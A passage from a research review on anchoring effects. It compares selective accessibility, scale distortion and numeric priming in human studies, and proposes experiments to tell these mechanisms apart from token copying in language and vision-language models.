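Some psychologists now regard the account as falsified. The experiments on New York's temperature and car prices suggest that this goes slightly too far, but the claim that an anchor selects which knowledge comes to mind has weak support even in people. So a language model that clearly showed this selection would not be matching an established human result.

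In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), participants compared each of thirteen objects with its own random anchor, all on the same scale, before estimating the objects. Each estimate followed the anchor for its own object, despite the comparisons in between. Selective accessibility predicts this if each comparison brings to mind knowledge about that particular object. But people could produce the same result by remembering which number went with which object, and a language model could read the pairings in its prompt, which would still contain all thirteen comparisons.

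### The comparison that stays in the prompt

*Anchoring effect* reports that people still show anchoring when they make the estimate a week after the comparative question. The question is no longer in front of them, so something must have lasted in memory. When a language model makes its estimate, the question is usually still in its prompt.

The main difficulty in testing selective accessibility in a model is distinguishing retrieved knowledge from word association. Suppose the prompt compares the price of a car with 100,000 dollars, and the model then gives a higher probability to "Mercedes". The model may have retrieved knowledge about the target that fits the anchor, or "Mercedes" may be more likely simply because it occurs with "car" and "100,000 dollars" in the training text. The association would raise the probability of luxury brands even if the model never used those brands in estimating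 the price.

The model's answer to the comparative question stays in the prompt too. Tam (2014) proposed that people first decide whether the target is above or below the anchor, then give an estimate that agrees with their decision. A model that has already written "higher" might likewise give an estimate above the anchor, in agreement with that answer.

Consistency of this kind does not always produce anchoring. Suppose a model's unanchored answers are 20, 40, 60 and 80, all equally likely, with an average of 50. If it answers "higher" to an anchor of 30 and then gives any of these answers consistent with that, the average rises to 60. If it answers "lower" to an anchor of 70, the average falls to 40. Its estimates are then lower after the high anchor than after the low one, which is the reverse of anchoring. This could explain some of the reversed items in the SynAnchors results.

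Consistency would produce anchoring if the anchor also biased the comparison, so that the model answered "higher" too often when the anchor was high. People show this bias. Chapman and Johnson note that only 15% of Jacowitz and Kahneman's calibration group guessed above the high anchor, but a much larger share of the people who saw that anchor said the true value was above it.

An experimenter can test for consistency by writing "higher" or "lower" into the prompt as the model's answer, regardless of what the model would have said. If the estimates follow that word more than the anchor, consistency is a better explanation than retrieved knowledge.

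### One item worked through

For example, the experimenter could use the average price of a used car on sale in Leipzig, which a model is unlikely to know exactly. The experimenter first asks for the price many times without an anchor, then sets the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers, which might be 9,000 and 40,000 euros. The prompt then begins with the question "Is the average price of a used car on sale in Leipzig higher or lower than 40,000 euros?", or the same question with 9,000. After the model answers, the experimenter adds one of the continuations in the table.

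| Continuation | Selective accessibility predicts, after 40,000 compared with 9,000 | Numeric priming predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "One car on sale in Leipzig is a" | Luxury brands more likely | No change in brands |
| "What is the average price of a used car there, in euros?" | Higher estimate | Higher estimate |
| "How many kilometres has the average used car there been driven?" | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
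| "What is the average price of a used bicycle there, in euros?" | No change, or a lower estimate | Higher estimate |

The first continuation replaces the word-recognition task. The experimenter adds up the probabilities of luxury brands, such as Mercedes and Porsche, and of economy brands, such as Dacia and Fiat. Suppose the totals are 0.30 and 0.10 after the high anchor, and 0.20 and 0.20 after the low one. The odds of a luxury brand over an economy brand are then 3 to 1 after the high anchor and 1 to 1 after the low one, a threefold difference. Using odds cancels out any change that makes all brands more or less likely by the same factor. If a brand name consists of several tokens, the experimenter multiplies their probabilities.

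The question about kilometres is a stricter test than the change from height to width, where a weaker effect could simply mean that the model ignores an irrelevant number. For kilometres, the two accounts predict effects in opposite directions. Expensive used cars are usually newer and have been driven less, so thinking of them should lower the estimate, while the larger number itself should raise it. The experimenter would need to confirm in a separate run that the model links high prices with low mileage.

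The bicycle question corresponds to the change from Antarctica to Hawaii. Knowledge about expensive cars does not apply to bicycles, so it should either have no effect on the estimate or make a bicycle seem cheap by comparison. The experimenter should choose between these two predictions beforehand, based on how different the model judges cars and bicycles to be.

Association between words could still produce much of the predicted pattern, since texts about expensive cars often mention low mileage. One control is to ask whether a used piano in Leipzig costs more or less than 40,000 euros, and then measure how likely the same car brands are. If luxury cars become just as likely after the piano question, the prompt has only brought up the general idea of high prices. The account requires a larger change after the car question than after the piano question.

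Another control replaces the number with an object. *Variations on anchoring* points out that under selective accessibility, comparing the target with an object can produce an anchoring effect, whereas scale distortion requires people to consider a number. In people, results from such comparisons have fit scale distortion better. A model could be asked whether the average used car in Leipzig costs more than a small yacht, or more than a washing machine. The prompt then contains no price to copy, although the model may still compute one internally.

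Chapman and Johnson's experiment with reasons needs only one extra request. After the comparison, the model writes a reason why the price could be close to the anchor, a reason why it could not be, or no reason. Selective accessibility predicts that only the reason against the anchor will change the size of the anchoring effect.

### Testing whether the facts carry the effect

If an anchor affects the estimate through the knowledge that the comparison makes accessible, that knowledge should still affect the estimate after the anchor is removed. An experimenter can test this much more cleanly in a model than in a person. After the comparison, the model lists five facts about used cars in Leipzig, without any numbers. The experimenter copies the facts into a new run that contains no anchor and no comparative question, then asks for the average price.

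The new runs leave out the comparison, so the model cannot copy the anchor, associate words with it or stay consistent with an earlier answer. Suppose the anchoring index is 0.40 in the original run, where the model lists the facts and estimates the price. If the facts it wrote after the high and low anchors produce an index of 0.30 in the new runs, they are enough to produce three quarters of the effect. If the index falls to zero, the facts do not produce the effect.

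A listed fact can reveal something about the comparison without containing a number, as in "most of these cars cost more than people expect." People who do not know which anchor the model received should rate whether each list of facts suggests a high or a low price, and the experimenter should remove sentences that refer to the comparison.

Researchers can also use the ratings to run the two-step analysis from the human study of examples. Suppose the high anchor raises the average rating by 0.5 points, and each extra point on the scale goes with an extra 8,000 euros in the estimate. The facts could then account for 0.5 × 8,000, or 4,000 euros, of the difference. If the anchor does not change the ratings, the facts account for none of the difference, however strongly the ratings and estimates are correlated.

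Asking for a list could itself cause the anchor to shift the estimate through the listed facts, even if the model doesn't use such facts when it replies with a single number. A further test keeps each anchor in place but swaps the lists, so that the prompt with the high anchor contains the facts written after the low one. Estimates that follow the facts would support selective accessibility, while estimates that follow the anchor would show that it has a more direct influence. To find out whether a model retrieves such facts without writing them down, researchers would have to examine its internal computation, for example with activation patching.

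### A partial analogy in the SynAnchors study

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang and colleagues discuss selective accessibility only as a "partial analogy" for anchoring in language models, and they do not test it. They call their comparative items "semantic priming" questions, after the human research, but the name describes only the procedure.

Huang and colleagues also relate selective accessibility to the prompt that reduced anchoring on comparative items by telling models to set their own criteria before answering again. They cite Chapman and Johnson in support, but Chapman and Johnson compared a reason against the anchor with a reason in favour. Huang and colleagues made no such comparison, so the reduction does not show that the knowledge the model used had changed.

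In another condition, Huang and colleagues gave the models a piece of background knowledge for each question. This loosely resembles the experiment in which people showed more anchoring after listing features of the target. The share of anchored comparative items rose from 38.3% to 43.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 43.3% to 38.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, a change of three items out of 60 for each model.

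On bare anchors, the share rose from 29.0% to 62.2% for Llama and from 35.0% to 42.5% for Qwen. These increases are hard to interpret because background knowledge can introduce another anchor. For example, a question about how many billion pieces of plastic packaging British homes throw away each year came with the added fact that the country has about 27.8 million households.

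## A changed use of the response scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed the scale distortion account in *A scale distortion theory of anchoring* (2012). Unlike selective accessibility, this account holds that an anchor changes the number people give but not their impression of the target.

### The same impression, a different number

Suppose someone would normally say that a giraffe weighs 1,000 pounds. After they think about a very light object, every number of pounds seems a quarter heavier than usual. 800 pounds then seems as heavy as 1,000 did before, so they answer 800. Their impression of the giraffe hasn't changed, so if they had to name another animal of about the same weight, they would pick the same one as without the anchor.

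If the anchor had changed their belief instead, they would also pick a lighter animal. The difference matters in practice because, as Harris and Speekenbrink point out, people usually decide based on their impression of a thing, not the number they attach to it. A zookeeper whose use of pounds has shifted would still order the right truck for the giraffe, but one who has come to believe that giraffes are light might order the wrong one.

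The account's predictions set it apart from its rivals. An anchor should have an effect even if it isn't compared with the target, because any number of pounds can change how heavy a pound seems. An anchor in tons should not affect an answer in pounds, and neither should comparing the target with an object when no number is mentioned. The distortion should also be brief, since the next number on the same scale will distort the scale again.

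### Evidence from earlier estimates

Frederick and Mochon reported four studies in which an earlier number shifted later answers on the same scale but not on a different one. In one study, people who first estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds gave higher estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds than a control group, but people who first estimated the whale's weight in tons did not.

Harris and Speekenbrink ran a similar experiment with an elephant and analysed the answers of 835 people. They added two groups who, between the two estimates, also said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant. The table shows the mean estimate of the giraffe's weight in pounds.

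| Earlier estimate | No comparison of the animals | Animals compared |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 1,131 | |
| Elephant, in pounds | 1,488 | 1,593 |
| Elephant, in tons | 1,065 | 1,588 |

Without the comparison, the results match Frederick and Mochon's. Estimates of the giraffe's weight rose by about a third after people estimated an elephant's weight in pounds, but did not change significantly after they estimated it in tons. Selective accessibility does not easily explain this, because what people recall about elephants is not knowledge about giraffes.

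In a second article, published in 2013, Mochon and Frederick asked people whether a camera costs more or less than an amount of money or another product, and then asked for the camera's price. The other products were a washing machine and batteries, and each cost about the same as one of the two amounts of money used.

| Compared with | Mean estimate of the camera's price |
|---|---|
| $900 | $376 |
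| A washing machine | $189 |
| $6 | $164 |
| A pack of AA batteries | $158 |

The two amounts of money produced a large difference, but the two products produced no significant difference. Bahník adds that, in the same research, an anchor affected the price people gave for a camera about as much when they had compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device as when they had compared it with the camera's price. Both findings suggest that the effect depends on the number and not on comparing it with the target.

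Harris and Speekenbrink offer another explanation for the washing machine result, which they call speculative. People may be less sure what a washing machine costs than what a camera costs. When they consider whether the two prices are equal, they may revise their idea of the washing machine's price but not the camera's. In the elephant experiment, people had already committed to a weight for the elephant, so the comparison had to affect their judgement of the giraffe.

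One of Mochon and Frederick's results also limits their own account. Estimating a raccoon's weight changed later estimates of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight did not. If the whole scale of pounds were distorted, estimating the tricycle's weight should have changed them too. Mochon and Frederick therefore hold that distortion carries over only between similar kinds of object, so the distorted scale is closer to "pounds, for animals" than to pounds in general.

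### Anchoring across units and dimensions

The last column of the elephant table is harder for the account to explain. After people had compared the two animals, an elephant's weight in tons raised their estimates of the giraffe's weight as much as one in pounds did. This result depends on excluding five people who estimated the giraffe's weight at less than 10 pounds, but they had probably answered in tons by mistake.

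A defender of scale distortion can reply that people converted the units. The median estimate for the elephant was 3 tons. Someone comparing the elephant with a giraffe might convert this to 6,000 pounds, and that number would then distort the scale of pounds. Harris and Speekenbrink accept that their first experiment cannot exclude this.

Harris and Speekenbrink therefore changed the dimension as well as the unit. People estimated a wolf's weight in pounds, said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than a wolf, and then estimated the giraffe's height in feet. Their mean estimate was 16.46 feet, compared with 19.84 feet in a control group that estimated only the height. Pounds have no fixed conversion to feet, but a defender of the response-scale account could still say that people worked out a height from a distorted weight. Harris and Speekenbrink find it simpler to suppose that people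 had come to imagine a smaller giraffe.

Their experiment with a random number generator weakens this conclusion. Low numbers of pounds reduced estimates of the giraffe's height, but high numbers, slightly over 4,000, produced a mean estimate almost as low, 15.69 feet. This was lower than the control group's mean, the opposite of an anchoring effect, though the difference was not quite significant. Perhaps any question about a giraffe's weight lowers estimates of its height. The wolf experiment had no high anchor, so it cannot rule this out.

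In a final experiment, people saw a credit card bill for $1,937.28 and decided how much to repay. Some saw a minimum payment of $38.74, some saw the same minimum written as 2%, and some saw no minimum. Among those who did not repay in full, the mean repayments were $220.62, $232.24 and $339.69 respectively. Writing the minimum as a percentage therefore did not remove its effect, although the median repayment was higher with the percentage ($150) than with the dollar amount ($93.64). This experiment is weaker evidence against scale distortion than the comparison in tons, because people can easily work out 2% of a bill and a minimum payment is relevant to the decision.

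### Twelve questions between the anchor and the estimate

Bahník's experiment with a separate random anchor for each of thirteen objects tested whether the distortion is brief. The 512 participants made all the comparisons first and then estimated the sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres came between each comparison and the matching estimate. If each new number distorts the scale afresh, the original anchor should have had little effect by then, and the most recent number should have had the most effect.

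| Earlier number | Effect on the estimate, in metres | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own anchor | 234 | 173 to 294 |
| The previous object's anchor | 18 | −10 to 46 |
| The person's previous estimate | 35 | 2 to 68 |

Each effect is how much higher the estimate was when the earlier number was about 1,000 metres higher. An object's own anchor had more than six times the effect of the person's previous estimate. Even the small effect of the previous estimate may have another cause, since people may tend to give similar answers to neighbouring questions.

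Bahník considers several ways the account could still hold. People may have formed an estimate during the comparison, while the scale was distorted, and remembered it. This fits poorly with the finding that an anchor has as much effect when people compare it with a GPS device as when they compare it with the camera itself, because those who compare it with a GPS device do not yet know that they will have to price a camera. People may also have recalled each anchor just before making the estimate, which would distort the scale again.

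A third possibility is that each object has its own scale. But the anchoring effect appeared for every object, and several of the objects were tall structures, including the Eiffel Tower, the Burj Khalifa and the Great Pyramid. It is hard to see why the weights of a whale and a giraffe should share a scale if the heights of two towers do not.

Bahník concludes that scale distortion explains well how one estimate affects the next, but contributes little to the standard effect of a comparative question. The other experiments fit this conclusion, since the best support for scale distortion comes from people who estimated one thing after another, and the results that are hard to reconcile with it mostly involve a comparison with the target.

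### What a response scale could be in a language model

A person has only a vague sense of how heavy 1,000 pounds is, so an anchor can distort it. A language model has never lifted anything, but it could have an equivalent. It might internally estimate how heavy the target is, then convert that estimate into probabilities for particular numbers. If earlier numbers in the prompt changed the conversion but not the estimate, that could reasonably be called scale distortion.

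A model that converts units exactly could still change how it uses the response scale. Knowing that 1,000 pounds is 453.6 kilograms does not determine which number, in either unit, the model gives when it has to estimate an object's weight.

An experimenter also cannot assume that a model will convert units exactly. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open-weight models word problems in which some quantities appeared in a smaller unit, such as 200 centimetres for 2 metres. Four lost at most 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, and many of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten.

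Smaller models may compare two quantities by looking at which numeral and which unit is larger, rather than by converting them to a common unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models of 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in which answer the model favoured, while the two cues of larger numeral and larger unit explained 76%. When Sasaki and colleagues altered the internal values corresponding to these cues, the models' answers shifted accordingly.

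This complicates any test that changes the unit. A model that relies on such cues may treat 3 tons as a small quantity because 3 is a small numeral, and then answer the comparative question wrongly. Its estimate could change with the unit even if its response scale were not distorted. Sasaki and colleagues studied only short answers, and a model that reasons before answering may write out the conversion correctly.

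The idea that the distortion is brief also needs rethinking for models, because the anchor usually stays in the prompt. Inserting other questions moves it further back but does not remove it.

### One item in seven versions

The human tests carry over to a model with small changes to the prompt. The target should be something whose weight the model does not know exactly, such as the largest bell in a typical Bavarian village church. Suppose the model's unanchored answers mostly fall between 300 and 1,500 kilograms, so the experimenter uses those two numbers as anchors. The last two columns compare the results after the high and low anchors. "Changed belief" means the anchor has changed what the model represents about the bell, as selective accessibility implies.

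| Version | First question | Final question | Scale distortion predicts | Changed belief predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit | "Is the bell heavier or lighter than 1,500 [or 300] kilograms?" | "How many kilograms does the bell weigh?" | Higher after 1,500 | Higher after 1,500 |
| Other unit | As above | "How many pounds does the bell weigh?" | No difference | Higher after 1,500 |
| Object choice | As above | "Which weighs about as much as the bell: a large motorcycle, a horse, a small car or a delivery van?" | No difference | Heavier object after 1,500 |
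| Other dimension | As above | "How tall is the bell, in centimetres?" | No difference | Taller after 1,500 |
| Other target | "Is the church's stone font heavier or lighter than 1,500 [or 300] kilograms?" | "How many kilograms does the bell weigh?" | Higher after 1,500 | No difference |
| Object as anchor | "Is the bell heavier or lighter than a family car [or a large motorcycle]?" | "How many kilograms does the bell weigh?" | No difference | Higher after the car |
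| Inserted comparisons | The same-unit question, then twelve comparisons of other objects with fixed numbers of kilograms | "How many kilograms does the bell weigh?" | Little or no difference | Higher after 1,500 |

The same-unit version cannot separate the two explanations, but it shows how large the effect is. Suppose the model answers 500 kilograms after the low anchor and 800 after the high one, which is 60% higher. If its belief has changed, its answers in pounds should also differ by about 60%, for example 1,102 and 1,764.

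To convert the object choices to kilograms, the experimenter can ask the model in separate runs how much each object, such as a horse or a small car, weighs. With only four options, a real change of belief might be too small to change the most probable choice, so the experimenter should record the probability of every option. The experimenter should also check that the question is sensitive enough, for example by telling the model that the bell is unusually wide. If this raises the estimate in kilograms but doesn't make the heavier objects more probable, the object question is too coarse to show that an anchor left the model's belief unchanged.

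The object choice has another weakness when the subject is a model. If the model judges both the bell and the horse on the same distorted scale, the distortion cancels out and the choice stays the same, as the table predicts. But the model has probably read many times that a horse weighs about 500 kilograms, so it might compare a distorted number for the bell with the remembered number for the horse and pick a heavier object. Using objects without a well-known weight, such as a full bathtub or a stack of roof tiles, would reduce this risk.

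The inserted comparisons need a further control because the original anchor is still in the prompt. For example, an experimenter could ask in one prompt whether the bell is heavier than 1,500 kilograms, and then whether the font is heavier than 300. A second prompt would swap the words "bell" and "font" but leave the numbers where they are. Scale distortion predicts the same estimate for the bell in both prompts because the numbers and their order are the same. If the estimate is higher in the first, it depends on which number was paired with the bell. Repeating both prompts with the numbers reversed would balance out any advantage of the object mentioned last.

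Two of these results would not distinguish scale distortion from numeric priming, which also predicts an effect when the anchor belongs to the font and no effect when the first question contains no number. Unlike scale distortion, numeric priming predicts that 1,500 will also raise the answer in pounds and in centimetres. The two accounts would be harder to separate if the unit of the anchor were changed instead, because its digits would change too, as when the same length is written in metres or in kilometres.

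### When the model converts its answer at the end

A model asked for the bell's weight in pounds could first choose a number of kilograms and then multiply by 2.2. If the anchor has distorted its use of the kilogram scale, the conversion will carry that distortion into the answer. The estimate in pounds will then be higher after an anchor of 1,500 kilograms, just as it would be if the model's belief about the bell had changed. A defender of scale distortion can make the same reply about the elephant in tons, and it is more plausible for a model, which can easily multiply large numbers.

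The unit test is therefore informative mainly when the anchor has no effect on answers in a different unit. If an anchor in kilograms shifts answers in kilograms but not in pounds, and the model has passed a separate check that it can convert between the two, a changed belief could not easily explain the result, because it should affect both answers. An effect in both units would be compatible with either a changed belief or a changed use of the response scale.

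Experimenters can look for signs of a late conversion. A reasoning model may write out the calculation. If a model answers at once, its answers may show the conversion, because models, like people, tend to give round numbers. A model that estimates directly in pounds should often answer 1,000 or 1,500. One that converts from kilograms should more often give answers such as 1,102 or 1,764, which are 500 and 800 kilograms. Rounding after the conversion would remove these uneven numbers, so their absence would not prove that the model had worked in pounds.

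The question about the bell's height is less prone to the problem because no fixed factor converts kilograms to centimetres. But a model could still estimate the weight first and use it to infer a plausible height. The object choice is probably the best of these tests if the model has not memorised the objects' weights, because it gives the model the least reason to use a number.

### A smaller response range in Jhang's pilot

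The closest result for a language model is from a small pilot in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separate from its comparison of random and reliable sources. Jhang gave models problems about a mixture of two groups, with an irrelevant high or low anchor, and asked for a probability. The answer had to be between 0 and 100 in one condition, and between 0 and 13 in another, where 13 meant certainty. The models gave five different estimates with weights, and Jhang converted the weighted average into percentage points.

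GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave answers that averaged 3.27 points higher after the high anchor than after the low one on the 0–100 range, and 0.87 points higher on the 0–13 range. This could be a hint that the anchor's effect depends on the response scale, since the model was estimating the same probabilities on both ranges.

But each cell had only four items. The two averages differ by 2.4 points, so a change of about 10 points on a single item could account for the whole reduction. That difference is also small compared with GPT-4o-mini's errors. On the 0–13 range, its answers missed the correct probability by an average of 5.1 points after high anchors and 9.7 points after low ones.

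Even a reliable reduction would have other explanations. An anchor of 80 is a possible answer on the 0–100 range but not on the 0–13 range, so a model that tends to copy numbers from its prompt could no longer copy it. Jhang found a related pattern in a larger preregistered experiment that had no anchors. The four models' answers repeated a percentage from the problem in 40 of 128 cases on the 0–100 range and in only 1 of 128 on the 0–13 range. The smallest number in the problems that used frequencies was 22, so no permitted answer on the smaller range could repeat a number from them. Jhang therefore does not treat the drop in repetition as evidence about a mechanism.

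The smaller range also made the problems harder, raising the average error on the larger experiment's percentage problems by 6.8 percentage points. Unfamiliar ranges affect models' answers in other ways too. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that when models stated their confidence on a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21.2% of one model's answers fell outside the scale, and more than 58% of every model's answers were multiples of five. On a 0–13 range, neighbouring whole numbers are 7.7 percentage points apart. Jhang allowed decimals, but a model that tends to answer in whole numbers could give the same estimate after both anchors and so appear less anchored.

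A better test would present both the anchor and the answer on each range. For example, the prompt could describe a random number as 10 on a scale from 0 to 13, or as 77 on a scale from 0 to 100. Scale distortion predicts a larger shift when the anchor and the answer share a range than when they do not. Copying predicts the same, so the test would also need a question that can be answered without numbers, such as which of several familiar events is about as likely as the one in the problem. If the anchor changed that choice too, scale distortion alone would not explain the effect.

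## The number itself: priming in people and copying in models

Unlike scale distortion, which requires an anchor on the same scale as the answer, numeric priming requires only that a person has recently attended to a number. That number then comes to mind as a possible answer, even to an unrelated question. A language model can produce an effect similar to priming more simply, because training teaches it to repeat tokens from its prompt.

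### Unrelated numbers in human experiments

In the first experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 116 students took part in a mock quiz. Those in the anchored groups drew a slip of paper, which always had the number 1,930 on it. Some compared this number with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of UN countries, which was 159 at the time. Among students who knew little about the subject, the anchor raised estimates after either comparison. It had no such effect on those who knew more.

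Students who had compared 1,930 with the number of physicians might also have compared it with the number of countries. The second experiment avoided this for most of its 549 participants. They copied an identification number between 1928 and 1935, checked something about it, and then estimated the number of physicians in the phone book. Checking the colour of the ink had a small effect (r = 0.16), and checking whether the number was above 1920 or 1940 had a larger one (r = 0.29). The effect was largest (r = 0.48) in a group that compared the identification number directly with the number of physicians. That group's estimates averaged 755, compared with 221 in the control group.

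Most of the anchored participants (79%) said the number had not influenced them, but their estimates still averaged 322. That is about 6% of the way from 221 to the anchor, far less than in the standard procedure.

In a third experiment, copying five pages of numbers near 4,500 raised students' estimates of how many of their fellow students would get cancer, but copying one page did not. Even five pages had no significant effect on answers to the next four questions, perhaps because students by then also had their own first answer in mind.

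### Digits, quantities and a general sense of size

If the number itself causes the effect, its digits should matter more than the quantity they express. Wong and Kwong (2000), in *Is 7300 m equal to 7.3 km?*, found that people gave higher estimates after an anchor of 7,300 metres than after the same distance written as 7.3 kilometres. In another experiment, 228 acted as either a high or a low anchor, depending on the size of the number people had to judge. In a third, which used negative numbers, people responded to the absolute value. Wong and Kwong concluded that people hold an anchor in short-term memory as a bare number with a unit or sign attached.

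The giraffe experiments by Harris and Speekenbrink are evidence against numeric priming. Priming predicts that a small number, such as 3 tons for an elephant, will lower the next estimate, and that a larger one, such as 100 pounds for a wolf, will raise it. When people compared each animal with a giraffe, the small number raised the estimate and the larger one lowered it. Apparently, a number's meaning can affect the estimate more than its digits do when people compare the anchor with the target.

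In *Anchors aweigh*, Oppenheimer, LeBoeuf and Brewer (2008) proposed *magnitude priming*, in which an anchor brings to mind a general idea of largeness or smallness and need not be a number. They asked people to copy short or long lines and then answer an apparently unrelated question.

| Task and question | After short line | After long line |
|---|---|---|
| Copy lines of 1 or 3.5 inches, then estimate the length of the Mississippi | 720 miles | 1,224 miles |
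| Copy the same lines, then estimate Honolulu's average July temperature | 84.0°F | 87.5°F |
| Copy a river-shaped line, then estimate the length of the Mississippi | 900 miles | 1,368 miles |
| Trace the same river on a small or large map, then estimate its length | 1,541 miles | 1,456 miles |

The article prints the first figure as 72 miles, but the difference it reports, 504 miles, implies 720. In the last row, the river took up the same share of each map, and the difference was not significant. Oppenheimer and colleagues concluded that a line's relative size matters rather than its absolute length.

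People also completed word fragments such as "B_G". Those who had copied long lines wrote slightly more words meaning "large", such as "big", than those who had copied short ones (an average of 1.6 out of 3, compared with 1.3).

None of the other accounts easily explains why copying a line would change an estimate of Honolulu's temperature, although that result was only just significant (p ≈ 0.04). Magnitude priming, in turn, has trouble explaining why estimating an elephant's weight in tons had no effect on the giraffe estimate unless people also compared the two animals, since an elephant is large in any unit. Oppenheimer and colleagues present magnitude priming as one of several processes behind anchoring, and accept that it cannot explain many of the findings that support the adjustment and selective accessibility accounts.

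### Numbers that people merely come across

The boldest claims about unrelated numbers have not replicated. Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, reported that numbers in people's surroundings shift their estimates. If so, people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Klein and colleagues repeated one of the studies in the *Many Labs 2* project (2018) and found an effect of d = 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. The original effect was d = 0.30.

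Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, ran three studies with Critcher and Gilovich's method and found no significant effect of incidental anchors. They found robust anchoring with the standard procedure, and concluded that people must think explicitly about an anchor for it to work. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, failed in two close, preregistered attempts to replicate an effect of numbers shown too briefly for people to notice.

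These failures are compatible with the findings of Wilson and colleagues, whose participants had to copy or inspect the number. Oppenheimer and colleagues call such effects fragile but note that other researchers have replicated them several times. The human evidence therefore suggests that unrelated numbers have a modest effect when people attend to them and little or no effect when people merely see them.

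A language model processes every token in its prompt, so it has no exact equivalent of a number that a person fails to notice. It can still give a number very little weight, as Qwen3 did with most of the bare anchors in SynAnchors.

### How a model copies a number

Text repeats itself. A medical report that mentions 64 patients will probably mention 64 again. A model trained to predict text therefore learns to raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

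It does this through *attention*. Before predicting the next token, the model assigns a weight to each earlier position in the text and draws information from those positions in proportion to the weights. When the next token should be a number, a position that holds a number may get a large weight. The information includes which token is there, and later steps can use this to raise that token's score. Suppose this multiplies the odds of the answer 87 by ten. Its probability rises from 1% to about 9%, and every other answer loses the same fraction of its probability. All of this happens without the model judging the size of anything. Researchers have traced this kind of copying to particular circuits inside models.

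How copying works depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Some models use one token for each digit, so 87 is "8" followed by "7". Others group up to three digits, so 87 is a single token and 2150 may be "215" followed by "0". A model that works digit by digit may copy the "8" and then produce a different second digit, answering 82 or 85. It may also copy the whole number, because once it has written "8", it can repeat the pattern in the prompt, where "7" follows "8".

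Copying can produce a human-like anchoring index. Suppose a model's unanchored answers to a question are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, all equally likely. With an anchor of 87 or 7, it repeats the anchor in 40% of runs and ignores it in the rest. Its average answer is 58.8 after the high anchor and 26.8 after the low one, so the index from means is 32 ÷ 80, or 0.40. The 1974 wheel-of-fortune experiment gave about 0.36.

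### Tests that separate copying from a changed sense of size

An experimenter can distinguish priming from copying by examining the whole distribution of answers and by changing how the anchor appears. For example, the question could be how many bicycles a typical shop in Leipzig sells in a week, with unanchored answers mostly between 20 and 60. The anchor could appear in an unrelated sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 87", which follows the wording of a SynAnchors item.

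| Anchor | Copying predicts | A changed sense of size predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 87 | Many answers of exactly 87, with the others in their usual proportions | Most answers somewhat higher, few of exactly 87 |
| 2150, in a model with one token per digit | Apart from exact repeats, more answers in the 20s, so a lower average | A higher average |
| "Eighty-seven", in words | A weaker effect than 87 in digits | The same effect as 87 in digits |
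| 7300 metres, compared with 7.3 kilometres | Different effects, because the tokens differ | The same effect, because the distances are equal |
| 87, shown in an image | A weaker effect than 87 in the text | The same effect as 87 in the text |

For the first test, the anchor should be outside the model's usual range of answers. If it were inside, the adjustment account would also predict exact repeats, because the model would accept the first plausible value. The anchor also shouldn't be a round number such as 50, since models often give round answers anyway.

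A smooth shift is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because a model that copies only the "8" will give various answers in the eighties. The anchor of 2150 helps test for this kind of copying because it is a large number but shares its first digit with low answers. For a model that groups digits into tokens, the experimenter could write 27,400 instead, so that the comma makes "27" a separate token.

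Writing a number as a word may not stop a model from copying it. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) started a model's reply with "The number five is the" and tracked the probability of each digit through the network's layers. The digit 5 appeared in the middle layers and persisted to the end, which suggests that the model converts the word into a digit internally. But this evidence is weak, because 5 was also the answer the illusion favours.

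The test with two units shows whether the written number matters, but a model that answers differently for 7300 metres and 7.3 kilometres may not be copying. It could be responding to the size of the numeral, as small models do when they compare lengths in different units.

Published averages are rarely enough for these tests. For instance, the relative error in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* cannot distinguish copying from random variation. The raw answers would show how often each model repeated 939 or 514 exactly.

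### Numbers printed on images

Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, tested six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models rated the visual appeal of 700 street scenes from 0 to 10. Each scene also appeared in six versions with the words "Rate this image as X/10" printed on it, where X was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

The anchors shifted the ratings of every model. They accounted for 18% of the variance in ratings for Gemma-4-E4B and 77% for Qwen3-VL-8B. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave a rating without first analysing the image, it returned the exact number shown on the image (2, 4, 6 or 8) for all 700 scenes. This is the clearest form of copying, with an index of 1 between the anchors of 2 and 8. Without the text on the image, the model's average rating was about 4.6.

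MiniCPM-V-4's ratings, by contrast, rose with the anchors but averaged about 1.2 points below them. This could be a graded shift, or a mixture of copied anchors and the model's usual ratings. The share of ratings that exactly match the anchor would help distinguish the two.

"Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction, so a model that answers 8 may be following it. Shalankin therefore tried other wordings on three of the models. "Score: X/10" was the most effective, although it contains no instruction. With an anchor of 8, Qwen3-VL-4B copied the number every time. The prompt asked for an answer in a field named "score", so the same word came before the number in both the image and the reply. A model that has learned to continue repeated text would be especially likely to copy in that situation.

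The wording "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the least effect, although it is the only one that offers evidence about the image. This counts against the idea that the models used the anchor as information. A bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

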